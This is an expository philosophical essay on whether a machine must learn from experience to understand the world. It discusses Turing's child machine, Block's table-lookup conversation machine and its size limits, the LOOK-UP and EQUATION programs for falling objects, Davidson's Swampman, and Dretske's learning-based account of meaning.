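# Whether a machine must learn from experience to understand the world

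## What does it mean to say that a machine must learn in order to understand?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can get its knowledge in two ways. Programmers can write it in as facts, rules or ready-made answers, or the system can learn, by changing in response to data or to the results of its own actions. The idea of teaching a machine is about as old as the field. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and today's leading systems all learn. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a machine can understand the world only if it has learned through contact with the world, and that no amount of knowledge from a programmer is enough for understanding.

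To understand something, as the word is used here, is to grasp how its parts depend on one another. Someone who understands a bicycle can tell you what happens when the chain comes off, which someone who has only memorised a list of its parts may be unable to do. People dispute what this grasp consists of, and much of the disagreement about learning depends on that question.

The argument for the view runs as follows:

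1. Correct answers are not enough for understanding. A machine can produce them from a list that somebody else drew up.
2. What such a pre-programmed machine lacks is a connection between its answers and the world, one that it formed itself and can itself correct.
3. Only learning through interaction with the world supplies a connection of that kind.
4. So a machine that has not learned does not understand.

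The AI researchers Thórisson and Kremelberg defended something close to this in *Do Machines Understand?* (2017). They wanted a testable notion of understanding, so they proposed testing whether an agent can predict a phenomenon, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it, and create or re-create it. Success at a single task is not enough, since an agent might manage it by following instructions blindly. Their example is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces suitable Chinese replies by following a book of rules. Searle concluded that there is no understanding of Chinese in the room, and Thórisson and Kremelberg agree that there is little if any.

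Thórisson and Kremelberg trace the problem to grounding, which is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about. In their account, a system grounds its knowledge by verifying it. The rules in the room came ready-made, and neither the man nor the room as a whole has ever checked them against anything. If the system had instead built its own giant table of rules, kept it up to date and tested its contents against experience, they wrote, it would have the beginnings of true understanding.

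Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because a rule that a programmer supplied can still be tested afterwards. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a firm advocate of learning from experience, allowed in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that people can give a system prior knowledge, so long as the system has some way of finding out whether that knowledge is right. If he is right, whether a system can test and revise what it holds matters more than where the content came from. A defender may answer that testing and revising is learning. Perhaps so, but then a machine could start with nearly everything it needs and learn by confirming it, which is a much weaker conclusion than the argument seemed to support.

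### Three readings of the conclusion

"A machine that has not learned does not understand" can mean at least three things, and different examples would refute them.

According to the **constitutive claim**, a history of learning is part of what understanding is, so a system without one does not understand, whatever it can do. A system that understands but never learned would refute this. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, describes a possible example, a system that runs a search procedure over an accurate map of six locations and the passages between them. It can work out whether one place is reachable from another and which route is shortest, including routes the mapmaker never considered. Wu allows that the system may have received its map from someone else. If it understands the network using a map that an engineer typed in, the constitutive claim is false. Defenders of the claim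 will deny that it understands, so the example will persuade only those who already have some reason to count this sort of route-finding as understanding. Wu takes no side on whether it should count.

The **practical claim** is that engineers could in principle build understanding into a machine, but learning is the only workable way to produce it. A thought experiment can't refute this, because the claim concerns what people can actually manage. A working machine could refute it if its makers wrote its knowledge by hand and it coped with new situations across a wide domain as well as a learner does. The domain has to be wide because writing the knowledge by hand is easy in a narrow one (a beginner can write a program that computes how far a stone falls in a given time). The record of hand-written systems favours the claim. Thórisson and Kremelberg reviewed attempts to write common sense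 into machines and found that very few systems held more than a few thousand facts or rules, with the possible exception of Cyc, a long-running project to encode everyday knowledge as logical statements. All of the systems made frequent and unexpected errors.

On the **continuing-learning claim**, a system that can no longer learn does not fully understand, whatever it learned before. A counterexample would be a system that learned, lost the ability to learn, and still fully understands. In the second half of Wu's example, two systems have learned the same map, and the learning mechanism of one is then disabled. Both receive reports about a different environment with the same six locations, covering all fifteen possible connections between them. The system that can still learn draws up a new map, while the other continues to use the old one. Before the reports arrived, the two would have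 answered every question about the original network identically. Anyone who thinks they understood that network equally well should reject the continuing-learning claim, but someone who thinks that understanding a network includes being able to cope when its passages change will want to keep it.

A machine can meet the requirement of one claim but not another. Suppose a machine has hand-written knowledge and a learning mechanism that nobody has yet switched on. By the constitutive claim it does not understand, because it has no history of learning, but it meets the requirement of the continuing-learning claim because it is able to learn. A machine that learned and then froze meets the constitutive claim's requirement but fails the continuing-learning claim's, because it can no longer learn.

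Thórisson and Kremelberg appeal to all three claims within a few pages, which may make their case seem stronger than it is. They object that writing down the universe as if-then rules would take more rules than there are atoms in it, which is a practical point. They also hold that predefined rules cannot be grounded, which sounds like a constitutive claim. Finally, they compare a system A, which has little or no ability to acquire knowledge, with a system B that is identical except that it has this ability, and conclude that A does not understand. This is the continuing-learning claim, and they reach it only on the condition that one already regards acquiring and deepening understanding by oneself as central to understanding. Someone who rejects that condition can agree that B is the more capable machine without accepting that A does not understand.

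### Experience, and how a machine gets it

"Experience" also has several meanings. A system gains *first-hand experience* through its own contact with the world, by sensing, acting and receiving feedback. *Recorded experience* is what others have left in text, images or other data, which a system can learn from without having been there. *Conscious experience* is what it feels like to perceive or undergo something. A child who touches a hot stove has both first-hand and conscious experience of it. A child who reads a warning label draws on recorded experience. A robot that touches the stove, registers the heat and avoids stoves from then on has had first-hand experience, whether or not it felt anything.

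Sutton uses "experience" in the first-hand sense: "You do things, you see what happens, and that's what you learn from." In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), he and David Silver, another reinforcement learning researcher, contrast AI trained on massive amounts of human-generated data with a generation of agents that they forecast will learn predominantly from experience. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) draws a similar distinction, between learning from static data and learning from interaction, and adds that this has little to do with how hard a system thinks. A system can run elaborate simulations over a fixed dataset, and it can learn from interaction by reflex, as long as it takes at least one action.

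Patel questioned whether people fit this account, since children copy their parents and go to school. He argued that nobody works out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the point about seal hunting but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which humans share with other animals.

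The four steps do not refer to conscious experience, so an argument that understanding requires it would need different premises. Thórisson and Kremelberg put conscious experience strictly outside their scope. Turing described a machine that learns from rewards and punishments, and he defined both by their effect on later behaviour. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes the events before it more likely to recur. He pointed out that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the machine's part.

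Most of the machines in question today are neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, a program compares the network's output for an example with the desired output, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the number of examples in a large model's initial training in the billions or trillions. By the end, the weights hold patterns that no programmer wrote. A language model typically begins by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, so it begins with recorded experience.

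Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards and penalties for its outputs or actions, adjusting its weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer beforehand, only a way of scoring attempts. Sutton complained that large language models have no goal and get no feedback about what the right thing to say would have been. This fairly describes learning to predict text, but not the training that follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers then train models by reinforcement, using human judgements or, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, rewards for answers that can be verified. A model trained this way does act and get feedback, although the feedback may come from checking software rather than the physical world. When Patel raised the example of mathematics, Sutton replied that the consequences of mathematical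 assumptions can be computed, whereas the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned.

Developers usually release a model with its weights fixed after training. The model can still adapt its responses to the instructions and examples in a conversation, which is called in-context learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that telling a model something does not by itself add lasting knowledge to its weights, although surrounding software may store the information in an external memory. Whether a released model "can no longer learn" therefore depends partly on what counts as learning.

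### What understanding might consist in

This leaves open what a machine would need in order to understand. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), by two cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, gives the most useful overview of the options. They start from the philosophers' idea that to understand is to see how things hang together, and treat every claim about machine understanding as a claim that some system S understands some target T. They distinguish two core accounts of understanding and two further requirements that can be added to either, without defending any single theory.

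Their running example has two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite set of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. Because the formula ignores air friction, EQUATION can be less accurate than a table of real measurements, and on an imagined test it scores 76% against 83% for LOOK-UP. Which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects?

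On a **model-based account**, understanding depends on a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. EQUATION has a better claim to understanding than LOOK-UP because it represents how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance), while LOOK-UP holds only a list of pairs. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) develops an account of this type, based on an internal model whose structure approximately mirrors the dependency relations in the target. The worry is that a system's internal structure may not guide its behavior. We would hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the law.

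On an **ability-based account**, understanding consists in what the system can do. Few people who use tests of ability believe that understanding is only a matter of passing the test, a view that would favour LOOK-UP. LOOK-UP fails when asked for a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION can still answer, so an account that values performance on new cases will favour EQUATION as well. Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses from stored answers, poses the same problem on a much larger scale. It remains difficult to say how far an ability extends beyond the performances anyone has observed. EQUATION's successes with objects in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

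Either account can also include a requirement about **causal history**, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. The model or ability must have come about through the right sort of connection with the target. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A second woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met her. Anyone who says that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, because the system's internal state and present abilities don't distinguish the two cases. The other possible requirement is **conscious experience**. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love,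 even if she uses the word correctly.

The argument for learning has a gap between its first two steps. Step 1 is the claim that right answers are not enough, and LOOK-UP is a good reason to believe it. But one can accept this claim and say that LOOK-UP falls short because it lacks internal structure or because it fails on new cases, and neither explanation depends on how the program came to be. EQUATION would do just as well on both counts if a programmer had typed in the formula. LOOK-UP's history may even count in its favour. If its entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to real falling objects, although Chen and colleagues think this would support only a narrow claim to understanding, not a claim to understand gravity.

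A defender of the constitutive claim needs an independent reason to make history a requirement. Chen and colleagues remark that, to their knowledge, nobody has developed the etiological approach into a general account of understanding. Its most explicit defence has come in debates about whether a language model's words can refer to Napoleon or to strawberries when the model is connected to them only through the people who wrote its training text. Philosophers have developed theories of reference in which history matters a great deal, but whatever fixes what a word refers to may not also settle whether its user understands the thing. A defender of the constitutive claim would have to show that it does.

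What S refers to in "S understands T" also matters, especially for the continuing-learning claim. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system, which is frozen after training, from an embedded system, which is the same model with access to resources such as tools or the internet while it runs. Wu likewise insists that a model inside its training procedure is not interchangeable with the same model without it. A frozen model may be unable to retain a new map, while a larger system that includes the model and a writable memory retains one easily. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether "the AI" still learns, because one means the model and the other means the larger system.

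### Turing's child machine

Turing came to learning through a programming problem. His paper replaces the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to tell which is which. He considered how large a program would have to be to play well. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favored the lower values and thought that most of the capacity was used for visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ (a billion) binary digits, about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was then using.

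He then asked how long it would take to write such a program by hand. His own rate was about a thousand digits a day. Sixty workers at that rate, over fifty years, would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 = 1,095,000,000 digits,

or 900 million if they worked 300 days a year. That is close enough to a billion, and Turing concluded that the sixty might accomplish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (The match is exact only if he meant binary digits of program; decimal ones would hold about three times as much.) A quicker method, he thought, seemed desirable.

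Turing considered three things that produce an adult human mind: its initial state, such as at birth, the education it has received, and its other experience. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He did not expect anyone to get it right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This would work much as evolution does but faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

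Rewards and punishments would have a part in the teaching, but Turing saw that each one conveys at most one binary digit of information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He thought the machine could do without legs or eyes as long as it and its teacher could communicate in both directions.

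Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* discusses using reward and punishment to educate "unorganised" machines, which were nets of simple logical components that one could train towards a desired function. The report suggests that the cortex of a human infant is a machine of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alan Turing* credits him for this work with anticipating neural networks, though his nets lacked the layers of later ones. By 1950 he had taught one child machine a few things, but he judged the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

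Turing's division fits current practice reasonably well. Developers write the architecture and the learning rule, human text and human feedback serve as an education, and trial and error supplies some of the rest. But he was wrong to assume, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. The first stage of training a large model now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

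Sutton rightly quotes Turing in support of learning from experience, but Turing supports only the practical claim. He preferred the child machine because it would save labour, even though its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it. He never suggests that the sixty workers' program would play the game without understanding. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and judged machines by their performance in the game, where a hand-written program and a well-taught child machine would face the same test.

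## Would a machine that plays back stored answers understand?

The Turing test judges a machine by its conversation alone. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that conversation cannot settle whether a machine is intelligent, because a machine could converse perfectly well and have no intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, and a machine with neither presumably understands nothing. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to anything a person might type.

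His machine works like this:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of different exchanges that would fit into an hour is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. A very large team of programmers picks out every exchange in which the second party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a definite person giving them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
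3. They record all these conversations on tape.
4. A judge types a remark. The machine finds the recorded conversations that open with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line.
5. The judge types another remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and types its fourth line, and so on until the hour is up.

A tidier version stores a tree instead of a list. The programmers store one reply to each remark the judge might make, and each response the judge could make to that reply starts a new branch.

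Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas Block's programmers can finish their work before the test begins. The machine does have the capacity to reply sensibly, so that capacity cannot be enough for intelligence.

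The machine would even appear to learn, although only its place in a tree of stored conversations would change. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a judge who gives his name as Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. The tree has separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, and the programmers have already written the right name into each one. A judge could teach the machine a card game in the same way and find that it followed the rules.

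Block does not treat the machine's inability to learn as a reason to deny that it is intelligent. He answers the objection that a machine recorded last year could not discuss this year's news by saying that someone can be intelligent without knowing about current events. He adds that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for twenty-five years.

Block mentions learning when he considers whether his argument proves too much. If the tape machine's intelligence belongs only to its programmers, the same might be true of every machine. Block answers that we would presumably make an intelligent machine by giving it "mechanisms for learning, solving problems, etc." Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a person's is, however much the parents did to produce it. When the tape machine makes a pun, by contrast, one of the programmers thought of that pun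 for that conversation. But learning is only one of the mechanisms Block lists. A machine that solved problems by a general method and never learned anything would also give replies that no programmer had thought of, and nothing in his answer implies that its intelligence would belong to its programmers.

### How big the table would be

Suppose that the judge has 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, and that the programmers store one reply to each. They need 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second, and for turn n

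1,000ⁿ = 10³ⁿ.

The machine would need about 10³⁰ stored replies for a conversation of ten turns and about 10⁸¹ for one of twenty-seven, roughly ten times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A thousand remarks is a very small allowance. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with a hundred sentences to the hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller because it branches only where the judge has a choice, but if half the sentences are the judge's it still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, and arrives at more than 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn. Fifty turns would then take the total past 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but nothing depends on the difference.)

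A program can avoid much of this growth by storing a rule instead of a set of answers. McDermott's example is a rule that stores whatever name the judge gives and retrieves it when the judge asks for it. This one rule replaces all the branches that differ only in the name. A programmer can write the rule by hand, so the program does not have to learn it for the table to be compact. But the program must still remember something the judge has told it, which at least resembles a rudimentary form of learning.

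### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block says the machine's impossibility does not undermine his argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. In a forum comment, NedBlock (2010) grants that the machine is impossible but adds that "that is OK because the point is a conceptual one". In the 1981 paper he also argued that the storage problem might be less severe than it looks. Matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes of stored answers could fit into a space the size of a human head. The judge could be restricted to Basic English, which has 850 words. And since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, a machine that only had to match them might manage with a few trees of stored answers and some tricks.

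McDermott dismisses the bag of tricks because the hand-written chatbots of his day relied on such tricks and were very easy to expose. He thinks that anyone who shrank the table to a practical size would have had to solve the serious problems of AI to do it, so the resulting program would no longer be trivial.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible but denies that this spoils the test. A table that covers every conversation carrying b bits of information needs about 2ᵇ entries. Shieber estimates that the universe can store between 10⁹⁰ and 10¹²⁰ bits, and to be safe he allows 10²⁰⁰. The longest conversation that such a store could cover carries

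log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits.

English carries about five bits per word, so this comes to about 133 words, or 40 seconds of talk at 200 words a minute. If the storage estimate were too low by a further factor of 10^1000, the limit would still be only about four minutes. According to Shieber, infinitely divisible matter would not raise the limit, because the amount of information a region can physically hold does not depend on how finely matter divides.

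The argument must also extend from the conversations a judge has tried to those nobody has tried. Shieber does this by treating the judge's questions as a random sample. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well on more than 75 out of 100 random ones would be less than about 1 in 500, and that chance shrinks exponentially with more tests. A machine that keeps passing therefore almost certainly has the general ability, which no physically possible table of stored answers could supply.

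In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) refined the calculation. A store as big as the universe could hold enough replies for about 37 seconds of conversation. But a reply also has to travel from where it is stored, and light takes billions of years to cross such a store. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a one-mile radius and a more realistic storage density, the limit is under six seconds.

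McDermott reports that the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot add that Turing never defined thinking. They say he needed to claim only that machines in the actual world think if they do well in his game, so a machine that could not exist there is no counterexample.

Block's imaginary machine is a fair reply to the claim that understanding simply consists in giving the right answers, even though it could never be built. But someone who has talked with a real machine for an hour can be confident that it is not a table, because no possible table could store enough answers for a conversation that long. The machine must produce its replies by some far more compact means. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* argues similarly that even in a room much simpler than Searle's Chinese Room, nothing could produce the required behaviour without appropriate mental qualities. That may go too far,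 since compactness rules out only memorised answers. Block also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. This computer need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and he thinks it is arguably unintelligent too, though he admits that he has not made the full case. Knowing that a machine uses a compact procedure also does not tell us whether it learned the procedure or a programmer wrote it.

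McDermott goes further and questions whether the table is stupid at all. Suppose researchers write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, and we are willing to call it intelligent. The program runs in a loop in which it reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs, and replies. Programmers sometimes speed up a loop by having the computer write out its repetitions one after another. Because the test lasts only an hour, a computer with unlimited resources could write out every repetition for every possible remark, until the program consisted only of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, type that", which is Block's table. No step in this conversion changes what the program does, so McDermott asks at which step it stops being intelligent.

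This makes the comparison with a toaster look hasty, but it does not show that the table is intelligent. Block claimed that behaviour can stay the same while intelligence disappears, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one. It also seems that any thinking that went into the table happened during the conversion, when the computer worked out the replies.

### Two programs for falling objects

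The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare Block's machine to someone who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table. Such a person does not fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that this treats a part of the machine as if it were a little person doing the looking up. But the comparison can be made without a little person, using two programs that Chen and colleagues devised. LOOK-UP stores observed distances, while EQUATION calculates them from d = 0.5 × g × t².

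Chen and colleagues invent two scientists who agree that LOOK-UP scores higher on the imagined test but disagree about what the score means. Dr Benchmark considers the score at least part of what understanding is and prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode considers it indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the data were produced.

Dr Decode seems to have the better case. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, while a LOOK-UP with entries only for whole seconds has no answer. To adapt EQUATION to the Moon, someone can change g to about 1.6, which gives 3.2 metres for a fall of two seconds. LOOK-UP would need a new set of measurements. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, connects understanding with the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things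 were different, and EQUATION's formula is at least suited to answering them.

New questions expose LOOK-UP, but they would not expose Block's machine during its hour, because its table has no gaps. The table does run out when the hour ends. Block replies that people have a limit too, and that nobody could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. One can object that a person's way of producing sentences would keep working if life and memory were unlimited, while the table would stop. Block accepts this, and points out that anyone who makes the objection is already comparing the mechanisms behind the behaviour, as he wanted.

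### Is learning the missing thing?

Block's machine has no general procedure for working out a reply, and it has never learned anything. A person who holds an ordinary conversation has a general procedure and has also learned a great deal. Comparing the machine with the person changes two things at once, so even if the machine plainly does not understand, the comparison can't tell us which difference is responsible. To find out, we need cases that change one thing at a time:

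| | Stored answers | General procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned** | A pupil who has memorised distances by rote | A trained network that has found a rule |
| **Built in** | Block's machine | A formula that a programmer typed in |

The pupil could have dropped the balls, timed them and measured the distances before memorising the results. The pupil would then have learned the answers from first-hand experience, but still couldn't give the answer for 2.5 seconds. Block describes a similar case, in which a person who understands only English memorises a stock of Chinese replies. He also suggests that a man with a photographic memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of brilliant philosophers supplied the lines. These people have learned their answers without understanding the subject, so learning is not sufficient for understanding.

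The pupil can be compared with a real network, a small one that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) first by memorising its examples and later by a general method. The network had a history of learning at both stages, so if it understood more at the later one, the change in procedure explains why. The built-in cases also suggest that procedure makes the difference, because a typed-in formula handles times that nobody entered, while Block's machine can give only the replies stored in it.

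The harder comparison is between the typed-in formula and a trained network that does the same thing. Suppose a network trained on measurements of falling objects ends up doing exactly the same calculation as EQUATION. Both give 30.6 metres for a fall of 2.5 seconds, and both give the right answer when g changes. Anyone who thinks that only the network understands has to appeal to its past, because its present workings are the same as EQUATION's. Many people will feel that neither system understands much, since each does only a single line of arithmetic. That would be a reason to ask for a richer procedure, but not a reason to think that training would make the difference.

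A defender of the constitutive claim can accept all this and say that understanding requires both a general procedure and a history of learning, so only the trained network could qualify. The table does not refute that position, but Block's machine does not support it either. The machine already fails because it lacks a general procedure, so we can't tell from it whether a lack of learning would matter by itself.

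The comparison supports the practical claim better. A formula for falling objects takes a minute to type in. But nobody has hand-written a general procedure for open-ended conversation that comes close to what trained language models do, and a table of all the answers would be too large to build.

### What Block says about origins

One of Block's remarks still seems to favour the constitutive claim. He objects that a purely behavioural account of intelligence cannot distinguish a machine's own intelligence from that of its programmers, and says that "only a partly etiological notion of intelligent behavior will do the trick", meaning one that takes account of the behaviour's causes or origins.

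To show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already works this way, he describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, using a trick he read about in a comic book. Jones has Black against the first grandmaster and White against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the quality of Jones's moves is no evidence that he is intelligent.

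The example does show that the source of a performance matters. But the objection to Jones is that he copies his moves during these games, and his education is irrelevant to that. He might have studied chess for thirty years and still be copying today. A program that calculated its own moves would not be copying, even if a programmer had written every line of it and it had never learned from a game. Shieber treats Jones as an example of a familiar weakness in tests that rely on interaction, and compares him to an impostor who passes an identity check by relaying messages between the checker and the real person. Taking away the second board would expose Jones at once, but isolating Block's machine would not expose it, because its programmers' contribution is already on the tape.

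McDermott gives more weight to how the table was made. He imagines one actor who answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, then a crowd of actors who prepare a reply to every possible next remark, then a larger crowd who stay two remarks ahead, and so on until the actors have recorded the whole tree of replies in advance. He argues that the judge is talking to actors throughout, so a table made this way only relays the actors' thinking and should not count as a contestant. Yet he allows that a table might be intelligent if a computer derived it from an intelligent program. The two tables could have identical entries and differ only in how they were made. That difference does not involve learning, since neither table has learned anything.

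Block himself does not think the machine's history determines whether it is intelligent. In a footnote he warns against concluding that the machine is unintelligent because its replies echo other people's. It is unintelligent, he says, because they are *mere* echoes, meaning that its information processing is of the most elementary sort. He also considers a machine with the same tape that came into existence by a cosmic accident. Nobody wrote its replies, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent. Elsewhere in the paper he uses "internal etiology" for how a system produces its behaviour, so his remark about origins need not refer to anything that happened before the conversation began.

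## Does meaning require a history of learning?

Block's machine leaves open whether a history of learning matters. To find out, we need to compare systems that work in exactly the same way and differ only in their past. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1980s, mostly to explain meaning, that is, what makes a word or a brain state about one thing rather than another.

Meaning matters to understanding because a system can hardly grasp how the parts of a bicycle depend on one another if none of its internal states are about bicycles. If a state can be about something only because of what the system has learned, then a system that has never learned understands nothing, and the constitutive claim is true.

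### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known case in a 1987 address, "Knowing One's Own Mind". He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

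Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman has thoughts or means anything by the sounds it makes. It cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because "it never cognized anything in the first place". It cannot mean *house* by the sound "house", because it did not learn the sound in a setting that would have given it that meaning.

His reasoning draws on an earlier thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, which Jackman discusses alongside Swampman in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*. On a planet called Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth, both ignorant of chemistry, could be alike in every way that affects how they use the word "water". Yet the word seems to refer to H₂O when the person on Earth uses it and to XYZ when the double does. The difference must come from outside their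 heads, and the obvious candidate is the stuff each of them has dealt with.

Putnam's case suggests that the same word can mean different things to two speakers because their pasts differ. Davidson needs the stronger claim that a speaker with no past means nothing. That doesn't follow, because, as Jackman points out, having no causal history is different from having a causal history with nothing.

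Davidson also allowed that an accidental or artificial creature could come to think. In his view, Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history with the things around it. A newly built machine would be in the same position.

### Davidson on Turing's test

In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson applied the idea to computers. A computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and he argued that typed answers alone cannot settle whether it does. To find out what speakers mean, an interpreter has to see what in their shared surroundings causes them to say it. A traveller who hears an unfamiliar word whenever a train comes in can begin to infer that it is about trains. Turing's interrogator sees only text. Davidson's objection was therefore that the test gives the interrogator too little outward evidence, not that it relies on such evidence.

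He also held that any meaning requires past interaction with objects and with other people. Other people matter because every response has a long chain of causes. A response to a train, for example, is caused by the train, the light it reflects and the activity in the eye. When two people respond to the same train, and to each other's responses, there is a reason to pick out the train, rather than another cause in the chain, as what they are talking about.

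Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts part of this. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that behaves just like a man called John but came together by accident. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", it does not refer to Plato, because nothing connects it to him. Kuczynski argues that this deprives Robo-John of certain concepts but not of thought. He compares it to a living brain in a vat, which cannot think about Socrates but can dream. It can also have the concept of a leg, since that only takes knowing what legs do. He thinks it would be absurd to call someone a better mathematician than their brain-twin merely because of that person's causal ties to the outside world.

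The point about mathematics seems right. A network that has found a general method for clock arithmetic need not have encountered a clock. But the brain in a vat makes the rest of the reply look easier to defend than it is. We readily credit the brain with thoughts because it is human and we assume it is conscious, which we can't assume of a computer. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. He argues only that if it doesn't, its lack of causal connections is not the reason.

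### How learning could give a state its meaning

Davidson said little about how a past gives a present state its meaning. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a mechanism that starts with information. According to his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes it certain. A reading above empty on a working fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, because the gauge would not give that reading if the tank were empty. Beliefs can be false but information of this kind cannot, so a belief must be more than a signal that carries information.

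In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske found the missing ingredient in learning. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his account with a rat in a box that contains a light and a lever:

1. Some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light, but it does not yet make the rat press the lever.
2. Pressing the lever brings food only when the light is on. Sooner or later the rat happens to press it at the right time.
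3. The reward strengthens the link between C and the movement that presses the lever. C gains this control, and other brain states don't, because C is the one that indicates the light.
4. C now has the function of indicating the light. If something else sets C off in the dark, C fails to do its job, and the rat has something like a false belief.
5. What C indicates helps to explain why the rat presses the lever, as a person's reasons explain what the person does.

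C's job in step 4 is a selected function. A state's selected function is a job it has because doing that job in the past explains why the state exists or has its present role.

Step 5 relies on a distinction between two sorts of cause. Suppose a friend's garage door opens on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why anyone connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Whatever explains the wiring is the structuring cause. In the rat, nerve impulses trigger the movement, but its brain is wired that way partly because C indicates the light.

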